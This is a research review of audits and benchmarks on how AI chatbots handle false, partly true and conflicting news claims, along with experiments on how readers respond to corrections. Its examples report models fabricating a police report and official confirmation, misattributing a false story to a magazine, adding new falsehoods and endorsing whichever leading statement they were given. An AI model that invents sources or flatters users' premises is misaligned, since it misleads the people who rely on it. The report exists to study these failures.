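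Full Fact's figure of 39 counts each claim once, however many models got it wrong. An AI-generated picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane is one of the 39, although Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all called it real. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so the figure can't be turned into an error rate. Its fact-checkers also choose claims they suspect are false, so an assistant has many chances to accept a fake and few to reject something genuine.

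About four in five of the 33 early errors involved a picture or video, and several of the posts were partly true. An arsonist attacked Jewish charity ambulances in Golders Green, London, in March, but the picture that Grok accepted as a photograph of the fire was AI-generated. ChatGPT and all three Gemini models said that a video showed a Unite the Kingdom march in May 2026. That march took place, but the video was from the previous one, in September 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake when it said that footage of a real 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated. Users would have been right to distrust the post, but the answer would have left them believing that the fire never happened.

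An assistant could give a correct verdict and still add a new falsehood. When the reporters asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities, one Gemini model correctly replied that there were no such reports. It then added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to the kind of fake news article that Full Fact often debunks.

Publishing a fact-check often helped. Every model that had accepted the Ryanair picture corrected itself, and Grok cited Full Fact when it changed its answer about the ambulances. But two Gemini models continued to call a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission real. Grok stopped falsely attributing a quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed that he was not the mayor.

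OpenAI and Google both objected to the method. OpenAI said that Full Fact had used the API, which software developers use to send questions to a model, rather than the consumer version of ChatGPT. It also said that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures or videos themselves, which probably explains some of the odder answers. When asked about an AI-generated picture of a rally in Wigan, Gemini 3.1 Pro said it showed the back of a bus and ChatGPT said it showed a car boot sale. Both seem to have guessed because they couldn't open the picture. But people also paste links into assistants, and an assistant that can't see a picture should say so.

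Google said the Gemini models were out of date and the developer channel was unrepresentative. It also said that answers from the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims. However, Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when fact-checks were available, so the retest can't show what the website would have told people beforehand. Old models also can't fully explain the errors, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, from Google's newest generation at the time, got seven of the 33 claims wrong.

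### The same question every day

In autumn 2026 Full Fact published the first results of a separate project, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. They scored the answers for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance and not amplifying misinformation. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

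Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central piece of misinformation on the more sensitive subjects. But models sometimes missed a change and presented an old rule or figure as current. Several also stated a rule that holds in one part of the United Kingdom as if it held throughout the country. Such answers omit context, and a reader in Scotland could act on a statement that is true only of England. In a handful of cases, models were clearly inconsistent over time, and one stopped giving a coherent answer.

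The questions were mostly about public policy, where an authority has already published the current rule. An assistant that misses a change under those conditions may well miss one in a crisis, when a death toll can change twice in an afternoon. Inconsistent answers also mean that a single round of questions, which is all that most audits include, can make an assistant look better or worse than it is.

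### State propaganda

Much of the most encouraging evidence about assistants comes from NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The American broadcaster worked with NewsGuard to test assistants on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each story: a neutral one, such as whether the event had happened, and one that assumed it had. In mid-July 2026 they entered all 30 questions by hand into ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude.

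On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, outlets aligned with the Kremlin blamed Ukraine. The researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, and all six chatbots rejected the premise. ChatGPT was even more useful when asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president. It pointed out that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data.

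An answer counted as a debunk only if it opened with a correct yes or no (or directly challenged the false premise), analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. NPR counted all other answers as failures, including "muddled" ones that met only some of these conditions. Google objected that many of the "failed" responses offered useful context and links, and that few people ask such questions. In one failed answer, however, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It added only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation, so a reader who stopped after the first paragraph would miss the caveat.

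Chatbots also did better than ordinary search results. NPR used a more lenient standard for this comparison. A chatbot failed only if it did not challenge the false story at all, and a search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story uncritically. AI summaries in search results did worse than either. Google's summaries debunked the stories most of the time, but Bing's usually did not. Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions, so its practice of withholding summaries on some breaking news seems to give little protection once a false story is a few weeks old.

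NewsGuard's own audit in January 2026 produced a result close to the July one, though it sounds more alarming. According to the *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. If all the remaining answers had been debunks, the success rate would have been just under 72%, compared with roughly 75% in July. The January test also included several less popular products, such as Inflection's Pi and Mistral's Le Chat.

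In earlier rounds of NewsGuard's audit, chatbots both repeated and debunked more false claims once they stopped declining to answer. In August 2024 they repeated false claims 18% of the time and gave no answer 31% of the time. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025) reports that a year later they repeated false claims 35% of the time and always answered. NewsGuard sorts answers into false claims, non-responses and debunks, so the share of debunks must have risen from 51% to 65%. Correct and incorrect answers therefore replaced the refusals in roughly equal numbers. The comparison is approximate because the claims change from one round to the next.

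NewsGuard (2025) counts non-responses as failures. Its 40% failure rate for June 2025 combined false answers (28.5%) and non-responses (11.5%). This is fair when a fact-checker has already disproved the claim, but for an unresolved rumour the same rule would count correctly withholding a verdict as a failure. The most repeated falsehood that month was that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown into Iran during the fast-moving war with Israel.

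### Counting every flaw

Other auditors have checked answers for any kind of problem, not just one false claim. In 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) had journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judge more than 3,000 answers from four assistants, including ChatGPT and Gemini. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy problems at 20% and missing context at 14%.

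The 20% figure should be compared with other audits of accuracy, because an answer with a misleading citation can still be correct. The 14% figure is closer to the problem of partly true claims. Popular Information's *What happens when you trust AI for news* describes a small distortion in one of Gemini's answers, which wrongly connected White House tariffs to goods related to fentanyl. The White House had imposed the tariffs on countries as a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl smuggling. Gemini had the right source, and the tariffs and their link to fentanyl were both real. The assistants may have been improving, since 37% of the answers to questions about BBC news had significant problems, down from 51% in an earlier BBC study, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals.

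The harshest audit comes from Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models. Its *Introducing NewsBench* covers 12,542 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in the first half of 2026. About 30% contained at least one factual error. For questions about the US midterm elections, the figure was 90%, but that also counts political slant and the use of foreign state media.

Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports that 44% of the chatbots' answers about breaking news contained an error, compared with 26% for "evergreen" questions, whose answers seldom change. The error rate was 45% for questions about Iran and war powers. In one answer, Grok falsely said US assessments had found that Iran no longer had an effective navy, air force or advanced air defences in operation. Public reporting accurately described those forces only as degraded.

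Forum AI used AI judges that agreed with its panel of experts 86% of the time, so the exact rates are uncertain. Anthropic, whose Claude did poorly, asked to see the underlying data. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain hidden errors, which fits the BBC-based test well.

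### Why the results clash

The same company's assistant can come near the top of one audit and at the bottom of another:

| Audit | Measure | Grok | ChatGPT or GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzgun and colleagues | Same-day questions answered correctly | 95% | 85% |
| Suzgun and colleagues | Altered questions answered correctly | 70% | 19% |
| Full Fact | Number of the 33 early errors it made | 23 | 9 |
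| Forum AI | Answers with at least one factual error | 43% | 9% |

Answer length partly explains the difference between Grok's 95% score on multiple-choice questions and its 43% error rate in Forum AI's audit. A multiple-choice question tests one detail, whereas Forum AI's judges marked a whole answer down for a single mistake. If an assistant gets each detail right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in an answer with ten details is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The two figures could therefore reflect much the same level of reliability. Part-by-part answers also have to get several details right, so an assistant should include only the details that the user needs.

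The age of the model might explain why ChatGPT did so much better than Grok in Forum AI's audit, though length can't. The BBC-based test used GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, while Forum AI's results include the newer GPT-5.5. The subject matter also differed. Grok was good at finding facts in news articles, but most of Full Fact's questions were about pictures and videos, and an accurate article about the event may not reveal that the picture is fake.

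Whether a claim is wholly or partly false seems to matter more than how boldly the user asserts it. The monastery question and the one about Jesse Jackson Jr. both presented a falsehood as fact. A search for the monastery brings up reports that Russia shelled it, which contradict the question. A search for the death of Jesse Jackson at 84 brings up accurate reports that seem to confirm almost everything the user said, and the assistant has to notice that they concern a different man. Grok made the same kind of mistake with the fake videos from Tel Aviv, treating reports of real strikes as evidence for the videos. Assistants therefore probably handle partly true claims less well than their three-quarters success rate against propaganda suggests, though no audit has compared the two directly.

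Leading questions still skew some answers. Forum AI gave the chatbots two opposite statements, that voter ID laws protect democracy and that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with whichever one it received. Claude and Gemini discussed both without endorsing either. An average over neutral and leading questions, like NPR's, can hide this kind of difference.

Testing an assistant through its API could understate or overstate how well the consumer app performs. Such a test may miss newer models, image uploads and other features of the app, as OpenAI and Google complained. But Suzgun and colleagues switched search on for every question, which can overstate performance because a consumer app may answer without searching. NPR's test avoided both problems because the researchers typed their questions into the chatbots by hand.

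All these tests except Full Fact's daily questions ended by July 2026, so they didn't cover the models released since September. Newer models may well search better and make fewer mistakes. The audits also couldn't include questions whose correct answer was that nobody knew yet, because auditors could mark an answer only after a BBC reporter, a fact-checker or a panel of experts had established the facts. That rules out a question about the tap water six hours after the explosion.

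## Laboratory tests of models

An assistant may fail an audit because its search failed, its source was poor or it made a mistake in reasoning. Researchers can separate these causes with a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with agreed answers. Most of the benchmarks described here give the model its evidence, so that a bad search can't affect the result, and test a single skill, such as noticing that a true claim leaves out something important.

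### Noticing what a claim leaves out

Early tests of this skill gave models much of the answer. *Beware of deception* (Singamsetty, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to label political claims as true, half-true or false. One example is the claim that electronic gadgets would be mandatory for a census in 2023, which omits that the government would provide them. As evidence, the model received one or two sentences selected from PolitiFact's justification for its own rating. Its F1 score was 82%, compared with 72% for a version that received the longer justification. F1 is high only when a model finds most of the claims in a class, such as half-truths, and most of the claims it puts in that class belong there. A second model used the evidence to rewrite misleading claims and succeeded 85% of the time.

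Tang, Wang and Tung (2025), in *The Missing Parts*, made a harder test called PolitiFact-Hidden from about 15,000 PolitiFact claims. They kept the paragraphs that set out the facts and removed those in which PolitiFact explains its ruling. In their sample item, a politician claims that unemployment has fallen to its lowest level in half a century and that this shows the government's policies are working. Official statistics confirm the fall, but most of the new jobs were part-time or gig work, and the figures no longer counted many people who had given up looking for work. The researchers call omitted facts like these "critical hidden evidence" because they make the claim's implied conclusion much less plausible. The claim also omits strong job growth in hospitality and retail, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.

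The TRACER method separates the facts a claim mentions from those it leaves out, infers the conclusion the claim suggests, and tests whether that conclusion would still hold if its assumptions were false. Adding TRACER to an existing fact-checking method raised its F1 score for half-truths from 44% to 60.5%. Labelling every claim half-true would have scored about 34%, since 406 of the 2,000 test claims were half-truths. Combined with a simpler method, TRACER found 79% of the half-truths, but more than half of the claims it labelled half-true were actually true or false. An assistant that made the same errors would often add needless caveats to true claims and soften its verdict on false ones.

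Better evidence would fix only some of these errors. *Debating the Unspoken* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a debate between copies of one model. A "Politician" makes the best case for the claim, a "Scientist" looks for missing or selective evidence, and a judge decides. With GPT-4o mini and twenty retrieved passages, the debate scored 56.5% on the half-truths in PolitiFact-Hidden, while a single copy scored 41.5%. Giving the debaters all the evidence raised their score only to 61%. GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, so a current one might use the evidence better.

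Some of the remaining errors may come from the labels. The 2023 test counted PolitiFact's "Mostly True" as true, but PolitiFact-Hidden counts it as half-true. The rating between "Half True" and "False" counted as half-true in 2023 but counts as false in PolitiFact-Hidden, so the scores of 82% and 60.5% measure different things. Lim also found that professional fact-checkers disagree most about these middle ratings, so no model could match all of them.

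### A label that covers two problems

Another widely used benchmark, *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), has a separate label for claims that are neither simply true nor false. It contains 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. Annotators broke each claim into questions, answered them from the web, and labelled the claim "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". In one example, the claim is that 50% of a group had been vaccinated by 1 February, but the evidence shows 33% on 31 January. An annotator can reject the claim because the rate is unlikely to have risen so far in a day.

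The label "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" covers both claims on which sources disagree and technically true claims that mislead by leaving out context. A model can therefore choose the correct label and still give the wrong kind of answer. If two agencies report different smoke readings, an assistant should give both. If a post mentions forty people in hospital but omits that most soon went home, the assistant should supply the missing fact.

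Models seldom label claims correctly as conflicting or cherry-picked. On AVeriTeC, RADAR's F1 score was 24% for these claims, compared with 72% for true claims and 85% for false ones. This weakness has little effect on overall accuracy because the label applies to only 6% to 8% of the claims. In the set that developers use for tuning, 61% of the claims are false, so a system that called everything false would be 61% accurate. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists an accuracy of 53.2% for GPT-4o without any evidence and 75.2% for HerO, a system built on Llama 3.1 70B.

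AVeriTeC resembles a crisis in that annotators could use only pages published before the claim. This rule was hard to enforce, and about 6% of the answers in the tuning set came from fact-checking sites, mainly because another organisation had checked the same claim earlier. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024), which describes a competition based on the data, reports that the evidence supplied to competitors included human fact-checks of some claims. AVeriTeC also leaves out claims that depend on pictures or video, which caused most of the early errors Full Fact found.

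### Headlines, pictures and false alarms

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What's Left Unsaid?*, tested whether models could tell when a headline and photograph give a different impression from the full article. In one example, the headline and photograph present an immigration operation as a coordinated crackdown on illegal actors, while the article highlights public concern that aggressive operations are affecting ordinary immigrants. Half of the 6,000 items are misleading in this way. In the test set, 67% of the misleading items were misleading because they left out background or conditions.

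| Model | Misleading items caught | Other items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning version | 71% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, reasoning version | 76% | 19% |

The reasoning versions, which work through a problem at length before answering, flagged more items as misleading but did not always catch more of the items that were. The larger one caught no more misleading items than the ordinary version and raised nearly five times as many false alarms. Accurate journalism also leaves things out. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) found that real news was more likely than misinformation to simplify complex issues, so an assistant that treats every omission as deceptive will reject a lot of good reporting.

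Li and colleagues also asked models to correct the misleading headlines by adding at most three words. Given an explanation of what was misleading, the models succeeded 86% of the time on average when they could rephrase freely, and 72% when they had to stay close to the original. Success fell to 17% when the researchers told them only that the headline was misleading. An assistant therefore needs to identify the fact missing from a misleading post.

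These items are probably easier than real posts. Two AI models labelled them, and the researchers kept only those on which both agreed. The model being tested was also given the whole article, while someone asking about a photograph from the chemical plant may have no article to compare it with.

### What readers conclude, and why

In August 2026 a benchmark called *RCMN* (Yi, 2026) tested newer models on two parts of this problem. It contains 2,216 messages from 2019 to 2025 that fact-checkers had investigated. Of these, 44% came from politicians and candidates, and another 31% came from social media or anonymous accounts. For each message, the benchmark records the conclusion a reader would probably draw, the conclusion the evidence supports, how emotionally charged the message is, its apparent purpose, and the main way it misleads. GPT-5.6 Sol helped extract the evidence, and human annotators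 checked every label a model had proposed.

One item used an August 2023 post in which Jim Justice, the governor of West Virginia, said credit card debt was "above $1 trillion for the first time ever". The models received the post, its author, date and setting, and a note that Justice had connected the figure to President Biden's economic policies. They didn't receive the fact-check. They had to state what a reader would conclude and identify the mechanism.

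All five models were good at predicting the reader's conclusion. Claude Fable 5's version fully matched the reference 97% of the time, and even Qwen3-VL-8B managed 84%. They were much worse at identifying the mechanism:

| Main mechanism | Share of misleading messages | F1, Claude Fable 5 | F1, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported inference | 24.8% | 58% | 57% |
| Exaggeration | 22.8% | 65% | 59% |
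| Omission or selective presentation | 17.6% | 46% | 28% |
| Fabrication or alteration | 16.1% | 63% | 52% |
| Authentic material in the wrong context | 11.2% | 51% | 35% |
| Misattribution | 7.5% | 41% | 20% |

This difference makes sense because a post's wording often reveals the conclusion it invites, while a model that hasn't seen the evidence has to guess what the post leaves out. An assistant could use its strength at recognising the invited conclusion to decide what to look for. If it recognises that readers of the credit card post will blame Biden, it can search for other explanations of the debt.

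The 97% probably overstates how well models would do with a bare post, because the note about Biden already contained much of the implied conclusion. The mechanism scores may be too low, since each message has only one main mechanism and the credit card post could reasonably count as either an omission or an unsupported inference. GPT-5.6 Sol helped prepare the data, which could also have favoured it on some labels, though it still scored well below Claude on mechanisms.

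Only 63 of the messages were not misleading, so RCMN is a poor test of whether a model accepts true posts. The models did poorly on those few, with Claude's F1 score at 39% and no other model's above 18%. This weakness would matter much more on X, where Grok rated two in five of the posts people asked about as true.

### When sources disagree

An assistant that searches will often find pages that contradict each other. According to *ConflictScore* (2026), Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that this happened for a quarter of questions, even when the questions were unambiguous. The right response depends on why the pages disagree. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 458 questions and about nine search results for each. Human annotators decided what kind of conflict, if any, the results contained, and each kind had its own expected form of answer. The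 last column below gives the share of answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, in its reasoning mode, that took the expected form.

| Relationship between the sources | Sample question | Expected answer | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, apart from details | When did the Titanic set sail? | Give the date without expressing doubt | 78% |
| Each answers a different version of the question | Who has the biggest airport? | Name the largest by area and the busiest by passengers | 83% |
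| Some are out of date | How many people have been on the International Space Station? | Give the newest figure, and perhaps mention older ones | 74%, combined with the next row |
| One is wrong | When did season 5 of Prison Break come out? | Give the correct date and ignore the wrong source | See above |
| Opinions or research findings conflict | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Summarise the different views neutrally | 36% |

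An AI judge marked the form of the answers and agreed with human markers on 89% of a sample. Gemini's answers took the expected form 68% of the time, but when a question had a single correct answer, they included it 91% of the time. The model usually had the right facts, but it often gave only one view or strongly favoured one in disputes, and it often hedged on settled questions.

The models had most difficulty recognising the type of conflict, and none classified more than 65% of the conflicts correctly. When the researchers told Gemini the type, 89% of its answers took the expected form. Asking it to classify the conflict before answering raised its score on disputed questions from 36% to 73%, but lowered its score on questions without a conflict from 78% to 75%.

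The test is much easier than answering questions during a crisis. Only five of the 458 questions had search results containing misinformation, and the researchers suggest this is probably because search engines rank unreliable pages lower. In the first hours after an explosion, there may be few reliable pages to rank above them. Preferring the newest source is also risky. If the fire service corrects the death toll from twelve to three at four o'clock, a website may still publish the old number at five. The assistant has to work out how old the information on each page is, because it may be much older than the page itself.

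Neutral summaries suit questions on which informed people disagree, but they can mislead when a fact is unknown. After the Minab strike, a summary that gave every government's account equal weight would have hidden the satellite evidence.

### Benchmarks that reward different answers

Researchers don't agree on how a model should handle conflicting sources. In a sample item from *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a memo schedules an event for 28 October, but a notice on a website moves it to the 29th. The benchmark credits an answer that reports "a conflict regarding the date" and describes both documents. Cattan and colleagues would probably mark the same answer down, because the notice replaced the memo and they expect the model to state the current date clearly.

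During a crisis, the best answer often includes both the new death toll and the old one, which the user may have seen in the post. The assistant should give the new figure first and then explain that officials have corrected the earlier one. Leaving out the old figure could make the user think the assistant had missed it, and presenting the two figures as a disagreement would suggest that nobody knows which is right.

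Researchers are similarly split over how models should handle conflicting research findings. Cattan and colleagues want a neutral summary, whereas *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (2026) rewards models for weighing the methods of competing studies instead of equivocating. It contains 3,602 questions about medical abstracts and separates real conflicts from apparent ones, in which two studies differ because they examined different conditions, such as different types of cell. This distinction is also useful for casualty figures such as those from Minab, some of which were compatible.

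*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) focuses on the opposite error, in which a model blends conflicting sources into a single conclusion without mentioning the disagreement. It doesn't count differences in the level of detail as conflicts, so a model need not report a dispute just because one page is vaguer than another.

Other successors keep the categories that Cattan and colleagues devised. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) reuses their classification prompt, and *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) adds questions that a model should refuse to answer. Of its 736 examples, 608 are answerable. Web searches did not reliably turn up enough facts that had changed, so 78 cases come from Wikipedia's revision history. Even these cases leave plenty of time between versions for somebody to write a reliable account,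 unlike the first hours of a crisis.

### Several conflicts at once

Real search results can contain outdated, irrelevant and false pages together. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) used RAMDocs, a set of 500 questions, to test how models handle this combination. They gave the models an average of 5.5 documents per question, of which 3.8 supported a correct answer. The rest were irrelevant or contained a false detail the researchers had inserted.

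One question is when Michael Jordan was born. Some documents give 1963, the basketball player's year of birth. One gives 1956, which is correct for a professor of the same name, and another gives 1998, which is false. A good answer includes 1963 and 1956, explains that they belong to different people, and leaves out 1998. A model therefore can't answer well by always picking one date or by reporting every date.

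The best of the standard methods, using Llama 3.3 70B, produced an exactly correct set of answers 32.6% of the time. All the standard methods did worse as the number of documents supporting each answer became more uneven, which suggests that the models partly favored answers with more supporting documents. This would be dangerous on the first day of a crisis, when false posts can far outnumber corrections, as they did after the Boston bombing.

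Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by giving each document to a separate copy of the model and having the copies debate, so that one good source could still influence the answer when several bad ones contradicted it. But the false documents in RAMDocs are ordinary pages with one detail changed. Real rumours can be more persuasive, because they may come with pictures, apparent eyewitnesses and an explanation for why officials haven't confirmed them.

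### Events after the cutoff

*CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on Chinese news and rumours without giving them any documents. RAMDocs and the other tests of conflicting sources supply documents, so they can't show what a model does when it has none and its training data is out of date. The *CANDY* data contain 20,435 claims from March 2017 to October 2024, about half of them true. For each model, the researchers separated claims about events before its training cutoff from claims about later events. More than 9,000 of the claims concern society or disasters, which the researchers class as time-sensitive.

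One false claim from August 2024 was that a butcher in Jilin Province had killed 12 people over a land dispute. The police found that no such case had occurred. A model nevertheless labelled the claim "Not a rumor" and cited a police report and the local government's confirmation of the number of victims, both of which it had fabricated. In a real crisis, an answer like this would be worse than simply agreeing with the rumour, because the user would think that officials had confirmed it.

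GPT-4o did best, averaging 76.2% accuracy across four wordings of the instructions. Guessing would give about 50%. The reasoning models did no better, averaging 74.0% for Qwen-QwQ-Plus, 73.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and 71.6% for o1-mini. Guo and colleagues report that models had particular trouble with time-sensitive events and with claims from after their cutoffs. Much newer models are now available, so these scores describe only an earlier generation.

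The researchers examined 22,000 of the models' explanations and found flaws in 4,891. Invented facts were the most common flaw, at 35%, while only 9% of the flawed explanations were too cautious to be useful. A test that marked only verdicts would have missed the flaws in 428 of the 4,891 explanations, because the verdicts in those cases were correct.

Some models also mishandled conditions in claims. One model rejected the claim that antibiotics can treat COVID-19 patients who have a bacterial infection. Its answer addressed only whether antibiotics treat COVID-19 and left out the bacterial infection, which made the claim true. Partly true claims often depend on such conditions, but CANDY labels each claim either real or fake, so it can't measure how well a model separates the true part of a claim from the rest.

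A benchmark like this also goes out of date. CANDY's claims end in October 2024, and a model with a later cutoff may have been trained on the articles that debunked them. The same could be true of AVeriTeC, whose claims end in 2021, and RCMN, whose messages end in 2025. A new model might score well only because the answers were in its training data. Questions written on the day of the test, like those of Suzgun and colleagues, avoid this problem.

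To handle an event after its training cutoff, a model has to estimate roughly when its training data ends, accept a credible report of something later, and search when it needs to. It can do one of these without the others. When Perplexity answered the question about Maduro's capture, it dated its information to late 2025 but still rejected the premise. CANDY can't separate these skills, because the models had to judge each claim from memory. Suzgun and colleagues switched search off to measure how much worse models do without it, which doesn't show how often an assistant that can search fails to do so when it should. A test of the search decision would need to include questions that require no search, such as why the sky is blue, because otherwise a model that searched every time would get a perfect score.

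## Experiments on readers

An accurate answer is useful only if readers come away believing the right things. Researchers test this by showing people a claim with a correction, confirmation or hedge, then measuring what they believe. Many report the result as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

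### What a correction leaves behind

Corrections usually reduce belief in a false claim when researchers ask about it directly. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 14,000 Americans in which warning labels cut belief in false headlines by nearly 28% and willingness to share them by roughly 25%.

But people can accept a correction and still act on the false claim, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *The Debunking Handbook 2020* (Lewandowsky, Cook et al., 2020), a guide by 22 researchers, gives the example of someone who hears that a relative got food poisoning at a restaurant and later learns that this was wrong. They remember the correction but still avoid the restaurant. Similarly, the resident near the chemical plant might agree that there is no evidence of contamination and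 still blame the tap water when her child has a stomach ache a week later.

The Handbook's main remedy is to replace the false explanation with a true one, because a retraction alone leaves readers without an explanation. The FBI did this after the Boston bombing when it named the real suspects, and the rumour about Sunil Tripathi soon died down. Six hours after the plant explosion, nobody can give a true explanation for the water. But if the company has said its laboratory is still running tests, that is a complete alternative explanation for the officials' silence.

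Short corrections seem to do little to reduce belief in misinformation. *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* tested them on 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. The corrections reduced belief slightly in Brazil and India, but often not by a statistically significant amount, and the effect was even smaller in the United Kingdom. Other social media users wrote the corrections, so the weak result may reflect who wrote them as well as how short they were.

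The benefit can also fade. In *The ephemeral effects of fact-checks on COVID-19 misperceptions*, Carey and colleagues followed people in the United States and Britain and found that the gains in accuracy disappeared within weeks, even after repeated fact-checks. This matters less for the resident's decision about what to drink tonight than for her belief in a cover-up, which could return long after the water company has published its results.

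### Order and wording

Correction framing is the order and wording an answer uses to confirm, correct and explain. The Handbook recommends stating the fact first, warning that a myth is coming, stating the myth once, explaining how it misleads, and then repeating the fact. Starting with the fact lets the writer frame the discussion around it rather than around the rumour.

This advice assumes that there is a clear fact to start with. The Handbook's example is about climate change, where scientists have measured the human contribution. For the tap water claim, the corresponding fact is that nobody has published a test, which is hard to make memorable. Lewandowsky and colleagues say that when the facts are too nuanced for a short summary, it may be better to begin by explaining why the myth is wrong. For a claim that is unsupported but not known to be false, an assistant would begin by explaining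 what evidence is missing.

The evidence that order matters is thin. *The Debunking Handbook*'s structure is a version of the "truth sandwich", which places a false claim between two statements of fact. *Beyond Belief Correction* notes that this widely praised format had very little experimental support. According to the National Press Foundation's *The Truth About Fact Checking*, the political scientists Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood found that neither the format of a fact-check nor the position of its verdict generally made much difference, though longer explanations worked better. Other experiments have found that format matters little as long as a correction contains the key elements.

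A developer could therefore focus more on including the explanation than on the order of the sentences. However, participants in an experiment have a reason to read the whole text, so the opening line probably matters more to readers in a crisis.

In two survey experiments on sustainability, people believed a false claim more when a true claim came before it, even if the two had no logical connection. When the false claim came first, they believed the whole statement less. The plant post uses the more persuasive order, opening with the true part, the explosion. An answer that begins "Yes, the plant exploded" and reaches the water three sentences later could have the same effect. Beginning with "The post is only partly true" should reduce the risk, but this is a guess, because the experiments tested claims and not replies to them.

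Researchers once feared that corrections would backfire and strengthen the false belief. They proposed three reasons: repeating a myth makes it familiar, too many counterarguments overwhelm people, and a challenge to someone's worldview makes them defensive. The Handbook concludes that backfire effects are occasional and unpredictable. Some of the best evidence on familiarity comes from three experiments with 1,718 people, which corrected claims that participants had never heard. Even after a week, the corrections had not left people more misinformed than a group that had seen neither the claims nor the corrections. The only study the Handbook cites on the number of counterarguments found that more relevant ones generally worked better. An assistant can therefore safely repeat a rumour once to answer it.

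### "Half true" as a verdict

Very few experiments have tested mixed verdicts. In *An experimental study of the effectiveness of fact checks*, 511 people in Hong Kong read a news article and then a correction of it. The correction used either numbers or a story as evidence, and came with no verdict, a verdict of "half false" or a verdict of "entirely false". Among participants who disagreed with the article, numbers discredited it more effectively than a story did. The study also found some sign of a backfire effect in this group.

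The experiment used "half false" as a milder way to reject a false article. Someone reading the post about the plant, by contrast, has to believe one part of it and doubt another. A single score can't show whether readers do this, because a middling score could come from readers who understood the post perfectly or from readers who now half-believe everything in it, including the explosion.

Some research supports putting a quick verdict beside the explanation. The Institute for Public Relations' *Correcting political and consumer misperceptions* summarises research in which corrections of non-political claims worked better with a graphic, such as a meter, showing how accurate the claim was. For political claims, the graphic may make no difference. A rumour about tap water may start as non-political and become political once people begin to blame the government. An opening sentence that separates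 the true part of a claim from the unsupported part might work like the meter, but it would need separate testing.

### Doubting what is true

Corrections address belief in false claims, but people also reject true news, as Pfänder and Altay (2025) found in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*. They combined 67 articles covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries, who had rated the accuracy of true news and of news that fact-checkers had found false. Participants were good at telling the two apart (d = 1.12), but they underrated the accuracy of true news more than they overrated that of false news. This bias towards scepticism was fairly small (d = 0.32).

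People showed no reliable bias when a story suited their politics, but were clearly too sceptical when it did not (d of about 0.58). The true part of a crisis rumour is often unwelcome to somebody. For instance, supporters of the American campaign against Iran may have wanted to dismiss the genuine footage from Minab, and an assistant that called it old gave them a reason to do so.

Pfänder and Altay compared true news with news that fact-checkers had already rejected. Their average doesn't measure how people react to partly true claims, which may well be harder to judge than either kind.

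Some attempts to fight misinformation also make people doubt true claims. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, randomly assigned 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong to see fact-checks, tips for spotting false news, news coverage of misinformation, or none of these. Participants then rated several true and false claims. In the United States and Poland, most of the interventions reduced belief in both the false claims and the true ones. The effects in Hong Kong were in the same direction but not statistically significant. Versions designed to avoid this problem, such as fact-checks that focused on the claim instead of the person who made it, almost never did better.

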